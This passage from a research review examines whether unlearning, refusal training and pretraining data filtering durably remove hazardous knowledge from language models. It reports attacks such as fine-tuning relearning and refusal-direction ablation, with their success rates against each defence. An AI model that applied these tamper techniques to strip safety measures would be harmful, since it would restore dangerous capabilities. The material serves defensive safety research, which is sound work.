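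Researchers can even turn an unlearning method into a way of training refusals by changing one vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a close variant of RMU that pushes forget-set activations along a chosen direction. When they replaced the usual random direction with one for refusal, a Llama model with eight billion weights lost about as much hazardous knowledge as before:

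| Version | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| Random direction | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| Refusal direction | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The last version refused every harmless request in the test, so it would be useless in practice. The effect was weaker in Zephyr-7B, where refusals rose from 8.6% to 37.5%. Still, the same procedure produced apparent ignorance with one target and apparent refusal with another. The paper concedes that its methods may only mask the knowledge.

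The reply is right about what unlearning is for, and a method that really destroyed the ability would differ from refusal in the way the reply describes. But whether RMU or NPO can serve as a control for suppression depends on how they train the model, not on what their developers intended.

### Does the control contain what it should leave out?

Unlearning can clear suppression of special blame only if unlearning is not itself suppression. For NPO, we can check this by comparing its objective with DPO's. Let p be the probability that the model now gives the correct answer to a hazardous question, and q the probability that it gives the refusal. Let p₀ and q₀ be the same probabilities in the original model. Then the two methods minimise

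NPO: (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

DPO: (1/β) · log(1 + [(p/p₀) / (q/q₀)]^β).

Removing the refusal term q/q₀ from DPO gives NPO, apart from a constant factor. Both methods penalise correct answers, and DPO also rewards a refusal. Łucki and colleagues also used the same hazardous question set for both. NPO is therefore too similar to DPO to serve as a control for suppression.

RMU also seems to count as suppression, though less clearly, because it doesn't penalise any particular answer. It trains the model to respond to a hazardous topic with noise, which blocks every useful answer without teaching the model a reason or value in its place.

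In that case, all three methods in the comparison were suppression, and all three were brittle, as a critic of suppression would predict. The result therefore can't count against the critic's view in the way the original argument requires. It doesn't confirm that view either, because the brittleness could also come from applying all three methods late, to weights that already held the knowledge.

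This classification could be criticized as too convenient, and the literature does classify the methods in conflicting ways. *SoK* classifies them by what they are intended to do. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that match a retrained model, and they sort the rest by their main aim.

| Method | *SoK* | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Intended to remove | Suppression of output probabilities |
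| RMU | Intended to suppress | Disruption of internal representations |
| Training to refuse | Intended to suppress | Refusal |

NPO is the only method in the comparison that counts as removal under the classification in *SoK*, and it was also the most durable. Łucki and colleagues say it "shows signs of deep unlearning". A critic of suppression could take this as evidence that removal outlasts suppression.

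That reading is hard to defend because the two formulas are so similar. The NPO version was also trained more heavily, which may explain some of its durability. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was ten times that of the DPO version, and it went through the data three times instead of twice. *SoK* itself later argues that methods intended to remove knowledge actually suppress it.

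That last step is common in the literature and creates its own problem. Researchers recover the supposedly removed knowledge and conclude that the method only suppressed it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) calls unlearning "capability suppression" and reports successful attacks on every unlearning method it tested, with fine-tuning among the most effective. *Suppression or Deletion* likewise decides whether a method suppressed or deleted information by testing whether the information can be recovered.

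Using "suppression" for every method that leaves the underlying structure in place is fine for describing the results, but it makes suppression a circular explanation of brittleness. Any attempt at removal that fails because the structure remains would count as suppression by definition.

The wider definition would also cover teaching values, the alternative that critics of suppression prefer. A model with well-taught values would presumably still have knowledge of hazardous chemistry in its weights. If leaving that knowledge in place is enough to make a method suppression, the word no longer distinguishes the two approaches.

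### Two goals under one name

A stricter definition of unlearning avoids this circularity but introduces another. Yoon and colleagues argue that controlling outputs and matching a retrained model are different goals that need different tests. In their example, a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning material without permission, then makes the model unable to answer questions from that material. The model may still use the skill it gained to solve new problems. A model retrained without the material would lack that skill, unless it learned the skill from other data.

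The usual formal version of the second goal compares the probabilities of ending up with particular weights. Let U be the weights that unlearning produces and R the weights that retraining without the forget set produces. Both vary randomly from run to run. For every set T of possible weights, the definition requires

P(U is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(R is in T) + δ,

and the same with U and R exchanged, where ε and δ are small tolerances.

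Fine-tuning turns one set of weights into another, so if the condition holds before fine-tuning, it also holds afterwards. With small enough tolerances, the unlearned model would be no more likely to regain the knowledge than a model that never saw the forget set. Unlearning in this sense can't be brittle, except to the extent that any model can learn new material.

The strict definition of unlearning therefore also settles the question in advance, because it excludes every brittle method, just as the wide definition of suppression includes every brittle method.

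The guarantee also depends on comparing weights. Yoon and colleagues allow researchers to compare behaviour instead, but Rosati and colleagues proved that two models can behave identically and still respond differently to fine-tuning. An unlearned model could therefore match a retrained one on every prompt, yet its removed knowledge could still be easier to restore.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, take the opposite side. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal it over one that never trained on the data but may reveal it anyway. A model retrained without the data can still produce unwanted content by generalising from other data, and a developer could forge a training record to pretend that unlearning took place.

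They also argue that similar weights don't ensure similar behaviour. In the simple model f(x) = a·b·x, changing b by a small amount d changes the output by a·d·x, which can be very large if a is large. This is a good objection to methods that only bring the weights numerically close to those of a retrained model. It doesn't apply to the probability condition above, because if that condition holds for the weights, it also holds for anything computed from them, including the model's outputs.

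Alkhatib and colleagues propose replacing retraining with statistical guarantees, such as an upper limit on how often a deployed model produces harmful content. Such guarantees may well be more useful than retraining for a company that keeps its weights private. But the statistical method they use as their main example assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used to set the limit, and it certifies one fixed model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model produces a different model, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

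If the goal is to control a model's outputs, it makes sense to ask whether refusal training or RMU does it better. But an experimental control for suppression should aim to leave the model as it would have been without the knowledge, and researchers should be able to check the result against a model that lacks it.

That is difficult for hazardous knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that removal, in the strict sense, applies to particular training data and can't target something a model has pieced together from many sources, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Someone also has to decide where hazardous material ends and ordinary chemistry begins, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a policy choice. WMDP doesn't correspond to any defined part of Zephyr's training data, so Łucki and colleagues had no retrained model to compare with their three versions.

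When full retraining is impractical, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a smaller retrained model or a copy of the model saved before it trained on the data. Either could replace the never-taught model in a relearning test.

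## Is every removal method applied after pretraining shallow?

Most of the tested methods that leave the pretrained weights largely intact are shallow. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which a model learned to behave as if it had never had a skill, yet relearned it quickly. One exception is copying a model's behaviour into new or badly damaged weights, though this can take much of the computation of a second pretraining. A few recent unlearning methods have also withstood small amounts of relearning.

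### Same behaviour, different starting weights

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, two students learned to imitate an English-only oracle, one starting from the weights of a bilingual English-Korean model and the other from random weights. Both trained on the same mixture of English and Korean text. For each next token, the training program compared the student's prediction with the oracle's by computing

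KL = Σ p(z) · log(p(z) / q(z)),

where p(z) is the probability the oracle gives to token z, q(z) is the student's probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero only if the two predictions are identical. It fell almost to zero for both students, so the one that had known Korean now predicted Korean text about as badly as the oracle did.

The researchers then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. The oracle had never known Korean, so it served as the control for new learning. The student with the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. This held at all ten learning rates they tried. They found the same pattern in a second experiment on arithmetic, where the original model could do all four operations and its oracle could only add and subtract.

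This result is evidence against the suppressive objective being the main cause of brittleness, because imitation does not penalise Korean as such. Even if imitation counts as suppression, both students had the same objective, and only the one with the bilingual weights relearned quickly. A critic could reply that the random weights held nothing to suppress, but then the difference comes from what the weights contain rather than from the training objective.

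Late timing is harder to rule out, because the student that started from the old weights was also the one changed late. But the experiment weakens one version of the timing explanation, that late changes are fragile because they involve so little data. The imitation training ran once through the whole pretraining corpus of about two billion tokens, as much text as the bilingual model had originally read, and the change was still easy to undo.

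The models had only 100 million weights in the language experiment and 300 million in the arithmetic one, so the result may not fully carry over to models thousands of times larger.

### Copying behaviour into new weights

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. The student that started from random weights relearned the knowledge slowly, which suggests that developers could make removal more lasting by unlearning it in the usual way and then distilling the result into a model with random weights.

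Lee and colleagues tried this with teachers unlearned by gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's prediction error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but its error on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

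Gradient difference clearly suppresses knowledge, but the unlearned behaviour lasted much longer in a student trained from random weights to produce the same outputs than in its teacher. Behaviour produced by suppression can therefore last, as long as the suppressed knowledge is not still in the weights.

The student's quality depends on its teacher's. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model scored about 87% on both the wanted operations (addition and subtraction) and the unwanted ones (multiplication and division). After RMU, it scored 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt. The RMU model's student also resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt model's student, though better than the RMU model itself.

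Training from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Unlearn the knowledge with an ordinary method.
2. Make a damaged copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained material, or has read the whole pretraining corpus once.

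The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + α · β · (random noise),

where α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement, and β sets the size of the noise. A higher α made relearning slower and repair more expensive. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to α, while the arithmetic models needed an α of at least 0.55 before they improved much. With α at 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic.

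At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

UNDO also helps separate two possible causes of shallowness, late timing and inherited weights. The unlearning and the repair come after pretraining at every α, but a higher α preserves less of the old weights, and the removal lasts longer. More damage requires more retraining, which might have helped by itself. But long retraining is not enough, because the student with undamaged bilingual weights had a full pass through the corpus and still relearned quickly.

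The results were weaker on a realistic task. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights that Google had trained on two trillion tokens. Their resources limited the repair to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that amount. With α at 0.25, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α at 0.35 it fell to 37%, and at 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

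Even the mild version regained hazardous knowledge more slowly than models that had only undergone MaxEnt or RMU. But when the researchers accounted for the loss of general knowledge, it did about as well as methods that use less compute. They attribute this to the short repair. If the fractions from the small experiments held for Gemma, an α of 0.6 would require 400 to 700 billion tokens. A developer that already plans to distil a model at that scale would need little extra compute to unlearn first, but any other developer would need a great deal of compute just to remove the knowledge.

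### What makes the old weights matter?

The oracle experiment shows that the starting weights matter, but not which of their properties makes relearning fast. Researchers have proposed several explanations. The unlearned weights may be too close to the original ones, they may lie in a region where small changes have large effects, or the edit may fall on parts of the model's representations that are easy to restore. They have also proposed elasticity, a general tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

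**Small weight changes.** Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set, which in one test was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A classifier retrained without them recognised just under half, and several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about that level. The researchers then fine-tuned both the unlearned and retrained classifiers only on pictures they were meant to remember. The unlearned classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier's stayed near 50%, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about the forgotten pictures.

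Methods that had moved the weights further from their original values resisted recovery better. To test whether distance was the cause, Siddiqui and colleagues added random noise to every weight, then trained the classifier on the retained pictures to repair it. A second method directly rewarded distance from the original weights. Both were much more durable than earlier methods, but the most durable methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

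This seems to conflict with *Distance Is Not Enough*, which found total distance to be a poor guide. Both findings can be right if what matters is which weights move, since random noise changes all of them, including those that hold the unwanted knowledge.

**Sharp regions.** A model's prediction error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. In a sharp region, a short step changes the height a great deal. If unlearning leaves a model in such a region, a little fine-tuning may be enough to restore the knowledge. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, tries to avoid this by training for the worst case nearby:

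minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + δ), for every change δ no longer than ρ.

Here θ is the weights, L is the unlearning loss, and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. SAM targets sharpness but does not consistently reduce brittleness, which is evidence that sharpness is not the main cause.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* ranks directions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's activation space by how much the activations vary along them when the model reads forget-set text. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the many minor components.

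The paper derives an approximate rule for this:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the rule predicts that it has reversed only about 3%. The derivation assumes that the weights move little and that the relearning text varies along the same main directions as the forget set.

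The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training can act only on what remains. Two controls instead remove the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. After relearning, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 31.6% for MCU, 36.9% for the middle-ranked control and 37.6% for the random control. For biology questions, the corresponding figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

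This is a better test than adding noise to every weight, because the three versions differ only in which directions they leave out. But the benefit depends on how many directions the method removes. When it removed only two directions for biology, relearned accuracy was 36.7%, worse than the 29.7% reached without MCU.

**Elasticity.** The experiments in *Language Models Resist Alignment* show that models tend to revert, but not what in the weights causes this. The recovery of the forgotten aeroplanes looks like an example, since nothing in the fine-tuning data pointed to them. A direct test would have to weaken the tendency without changing anything else. Damaging the weights comes closest, but it also moves them further from the original, so any change in recovery could be due to either the weaker tendency or the greater distance.

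### Attempts at durable unlearning

TAR, a method for tamper-resistant training, starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning. It simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model would remain as uncertain as possible about the forbidden material after such an attack. According to Lee and colleagues, TAR's developers reported that it resisted most of the attacks they tried, but a few restored the knowledge completely. Lee's team left TAR out of their comparison because they could not find settings that preserved enough of the model's general ability.

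Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers, whichever unlearning method came before it. Image classifiers differ greatly from the language models TAR was designed for, but Shone and Dunlap's results on language models are consistent with this finding, since TAR seemed to hide the right answers without removing them.

Methods that do well against one form of fine-tuning often fail against another. RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material, resisted some of the relearning set-ups Lee's team tried on Gemma but not others. In the small language and arithmetic models, RepNoise and SAM lost much of their effect when relearning increased from 40 steps to 500, while UNDO kept more of its effect.

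The most detailed scores come from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which uses Deeb and Roger's test, where a model relearns some of the forgotten facts and is then tested on the others. The paper combines existing unlearning methods with three additions, SAM, MCU and CIR. CIR removes the largest shared components from each weight update, whereas MCU removes them from the activations that the loss measures. MLP Breaking, one of the existing methods, changes the outputs of the blocks where language models seem to store many facts until those outputs no longer resemble the originals.

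The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning. Accuracy here means the average probability the model assigns to the correct option, so guessing scores about 25%. The last column gives general knowledge after unlearning cybersecurity.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 | 60.6 |
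| NPO + SAM | 27.7 → 57.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 | 25.8 → 62.9 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 | 65.3 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 | 64.7 |

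Relearning restored 99% of the cybersecurity accuracy that NPO had removed and 90% of what RMU had removed. It restored 18% of what MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU had removed together, and only 7% when SAM replaced MCU. Both combinations barely reduced general knowledge.

CIR contributed more than MCU to resisting relearning. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered relearned cybersecurity accuracy by less than a point, while adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by almost 19 points. SAM did not improve NPO on cybersecurity. With CIR in place, however, SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity, though worse on biology and dates. Flatness and the choice of components may therefore both matter, with neither sufficient alone.

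The starting scores also differ. MLP Breaking with CIR began at 20.2%, below chance, so part of its rise could be a return to ordinary guessing. The paper's comparison at nearly equal starting scores avoids this problem. On cybersecurity, relearning raised accuracy from about 24% to 38.9% without MCU and to 32.6% with it. On biology, accuracy rose from about 23% to 29.6% without MCU and to 25.4% with it.

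They also fine-tuned the unlearned model to bring its activations closer to the original model's. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 19.1% to 35.8% without MCU, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% with it. This attack requires the original model, and an attacker who had that would have no reason to recover the unlearned one. Still, if unlearning with MCU had only blocked access to the facts, such detailed guidance should have restored that access.

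Other models gave less uniform results. In Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity accuracy still rose from 29.0% to 36.4% with both CIR and MCU, while in Gemma2-9B it rose only from 22.4% to 24.3%.

### How much relearning can these methods withstand?

Not every removal method applied after pretraining is shallow, at least when the attacker has little material to retrain on. In tests on hazardous knowledge, the best combinations of methods kept scores within a few points of chance after 100 passes over material from about 160 cybersecurity questions or 115 biology questions. This is a real improvement, since dozens of steps have been enough to undo the leading methods. But the held-out tests contained only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions, so differences of a few points between the best methods may be due to chance.

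These tests also made many passes over a little text, so they do not show whether CIR, SAM or MCU would hold against fine-tuning on millions of tokens of new material. Lee's team used about eight million tokens in the language experiment. There, distillation into random weights held up about as well as a model that had never learned the skill, which is the most any removal method can achieve. But this method discards the pretrained weights, so it is closer to a second pretraining than to an edit.

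The claim is therefore best supported for methods that keep most of the old weights and are tested against an attacker with millions of tokens. Under those conditions, no method in these comparisons matches a model that never had the knowledge.

The smaller successes still weaken the case against suppression. MLP Breaking, with or without CIR and MCU, disrupts the model's processing of the forbidden material without teaching it a reason or a value. Yet relearned accuracy on cybersecurity fell from 55.8% to 31.6%, so suppression can be much less brittle depending on where in the model it acts.

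### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have also changed refusal training so that no single direction controls refusal. One cheap way is to vary the wording. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusal is easy to cancel partly because so many refusals begin alike. When a model learns to start an answer with token r, training pushes its final activations in the direction

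w(r) − Σ p(z) · w(z),

where w(z) is the list of weights that the model uses to score token z, and p(z) is the probability it currently gives to that token. If every refusal starts with "I", every example contributes the same w("I"), and the pushes tend to line up.

Labunets measures how concentrated a set of such pushes is by its stable rank, which is close to 1 when nearly all of them lie along one direction and higher when they spread over several. For the opening tokens themselves, the formula is simple:

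stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token).

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo model that Labunets studied, the activations behind refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, even across 60 prompts.

To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every copy got the same questions, but the refusals it learned began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the time, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before the test. Cancelling the refusal direction then removed fewer refusals from the copies that had learned more varied openings.

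The attack cancelled only one direction, and a stronger attack might cancel several. Labunets also tested only one small model and concedes that varied wording is unlikely to be a complete defence. But the experiment kept the same questions and the same goal of refusing them, so it is another case in which suppression became harder to remove even though no values or reasons were added.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build several independent refusal mechanisms deliberately. Their method repeats three steps:

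1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Cancel that direction, along with all the directions found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while those directions are cancelled, and to keep answering harmless ones as before.

Each round forces the model to refuse in another way. After up to ten rounds, the researchers tested whether cancelling one direction still made the models answer harmful requests. They found the direction either by comparing average activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done, or by optimising the direction's effect on refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer after the cancellation.

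| Model | Average difference, ordinary model | Average difference, retrained model | Optimised direction, ordinary model | Optimised direction, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5 | 1.5 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 91.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 60.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

In Llama3-8B, cancelling all ten directions found during training produced harmful answers to only 1% of requests. A comparison version, trained by cancelling only the newest direction in each round, also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but cancelling all of them raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%. Having several refusal directions is therefore not enough to keep a model refusing if they depend on one another.

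The retrained Llama3-8B was still more vulnerable to one newly optimised direction, at 17.0%, than to the loss of all ten old ones. Its refusals evidently relied on at least one direction that the training had not covered. Coalson and Hong also report that the last five training directions were almost inactive when the model read harmful prompts, and they suspect that the later rounds taught the model forms of refusal that no single direction captures.

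The retrained models gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time on average against six kinds of adversarial prompt, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The training also made some models less likely to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B answered 92% of them, down from 98%, and Gemma2-9B answered 76%, down from 100%.

A simpler method sometimes works about as well. With safety recovery examples, which are partly harmful answers that switch to a refusal, 9.0% of Llama3-8B's answers were harmful, averaged over the two kinds of cancelled direction, compared with 8.5% with the new method. The examples helped Gemma2-9B much less, averaging 32.5% harmful answers compared with 0% with the new method.

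Adversarial prompts and cancelling directions don't change the weights, so these results don't show how much fine-tuning the refusals could survive. Fine-tuning may damage several refusal mechanisms at once. That would fit the finding in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that restoring the refusal direction after fine-tuning brings back only some of the refusals.

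## Do removal and suppression last when they happen during pretraining?

Removal and suppression both last longer when they happen during pretraining than when comparable measures are applied afterwards. In the most direct test, researchers penalised a model for predicting medical text, then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring its predictions back to normal. Applying the penalty after pretraining made almost no difference, but applying it throughout pretraining multiplied the fine-tuning needed by more than 13. The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Filtering the pretraining data withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning in one experiment but cost less than $80 to reverse in another.

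Nearly all the methods in the last section started from a finished model, so it was hard to tell whether their brittleness came from late timing or inherited weights. Researchers can separate the two by applying the same penalty while the knowledge is still forming. If late timing causes the brittleness, the penalty's effect should then last. Filtering shows how much fine-tuning a model needs to learn the material for the first time. That amount is a natural upper limit on the durability of any method that only removes knowledge, though filtering can't settle whether timing causes brittleness.

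### Deleting whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 documents that accompany the biology part of WMDP. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version added a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the term list would have deleted. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

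The researchers found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare it with the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. On multiple choice, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking.

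Circuit breaking, the main baseline, is applied after pretraining and resembles RMU. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction. A second baseline also trains the model to withstand simulated interference with its activations.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the baselines did. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This second result is better evidence than the first that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

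Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The experiments used models of only one size, none trained as a chatbot, and tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

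The team also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a Claude model rewrite the biology documents with incorrect content and mixed the rewritten versions into the final stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. Replacing unwanted knowledge after pretraining did not clearly help either.

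Filtering can also leave much of a capability intact. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, so the model apparently kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

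### Deleting single tokens

One reason for such leaks is that a mostly harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

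They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then masked the loss on them or removed them. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model doesn't read it either.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had more effect on the larger ones. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30 of the compute.

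To test tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For the largest models, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and removal 13 times as many. The difference between masking and removal suggests that a model learns a fair amount about medicine from medical text that appears only as context.

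Filtering's advantage over RMU also grew with model size. Undoing each method took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, but that share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. The RMU models began much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but their error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

Rathi and Radford found that a model ignorant of medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. They suggest that the token-removal model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

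### Penalising medical text throughout pretraining

Filtering withholds material, whereas Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained models against it. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their method, also called DETER, has four steps:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in the corpus by how medical they are. The researchers set aside the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens.
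2. From these they keep the most medical ones, equal to 5% of the corpus, as a suppression set.
3. The model pretrains in the ordinary way on the remaining 80%.
4. Every 50 steps, the training program takes one extra step that makes the model worse at predicting a batch from the suppression set.

In simplified form, the two kinds of update are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text),

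where θ is the weights, L the prediction error, ∇L the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η the learning rate. The constant c makes the suppression steps larger. It was 5 in most models and 3 in the largest. The suppression step is plain gradient ascent, and it adds about 2% to the cost of training.

Glarou and Jaggi compared DETER with filtering alone, token filtering and RMU. They applied RMU to the filtered model, not one trained on the medical documents, and used as many tokens of medical text as they had for DETER. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its error on new PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

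| Weights | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

DETER's advantage grew with every increase in model size, while RMU's stayed small. DETER did limited damage to other knowledge. In the largest model, error on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. Error on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for RMU.

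Because RMU started from the filtered model, its figure includes the tokens needed to learn medical text that the model had never read. Filtering alone accounts for 0.10 million of the 0.15 million tokens at the largest size. RMU added only about 0.05 million, little more than one fine-tuning step of 40,960 tokens. The RMU models' error fell quickly to about the level of the filtered model, as if fine-tuning had undone RMU but not the filtering.

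RMU and gradient ascent are different methods, so that comparison doesn't isolate timing. A less prominent experiment comes closer, in which Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents to the finished filtered model with 521 million weights. The resulting model took only about 1.05 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER, which applies the same penalty during pretraining. The two models had about the same error on general text.

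However, DETER had raised the error on PubMed text by 11.10 and late gradient ascent by only 0.47, so the DETER model had much more lost performance to recover. A stronger late penalty would presumably have damaged general knowledge too much, because there was no ordinary pretraining between the steps to repair it.

That distance doesn't seem to be the main reason for its resistance. Training programs keep running averages of past updates to guide the next one, and DETER keeps separate averages for its two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi made the steps share their averages in a small model, error on PubMed text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But the two versions took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone, and most of the extra error disappeared within a few fine-tuning steps.

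### What the 20-fold figure measures

Every method in the DETER experiments failed quickly under fine-tuning. At the largest model size, the methods withstood between 0.10 million tokens (two to three steps) and 2.09 million tokens (about 51 steps). Even the higher figure is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. EleutherAI's filtered models, by contrast, withstood thousands of steps.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the target. Filtering had raised the largest model's error on PubMed text by only 0.21, so there was little to recover, and a model can recover some of it by learning how medical articles are written. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's error on the answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. The gap was 1.54 when the filtered model reached the PubMed target, so it had learned to predict the articles without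 getting better at the questions.

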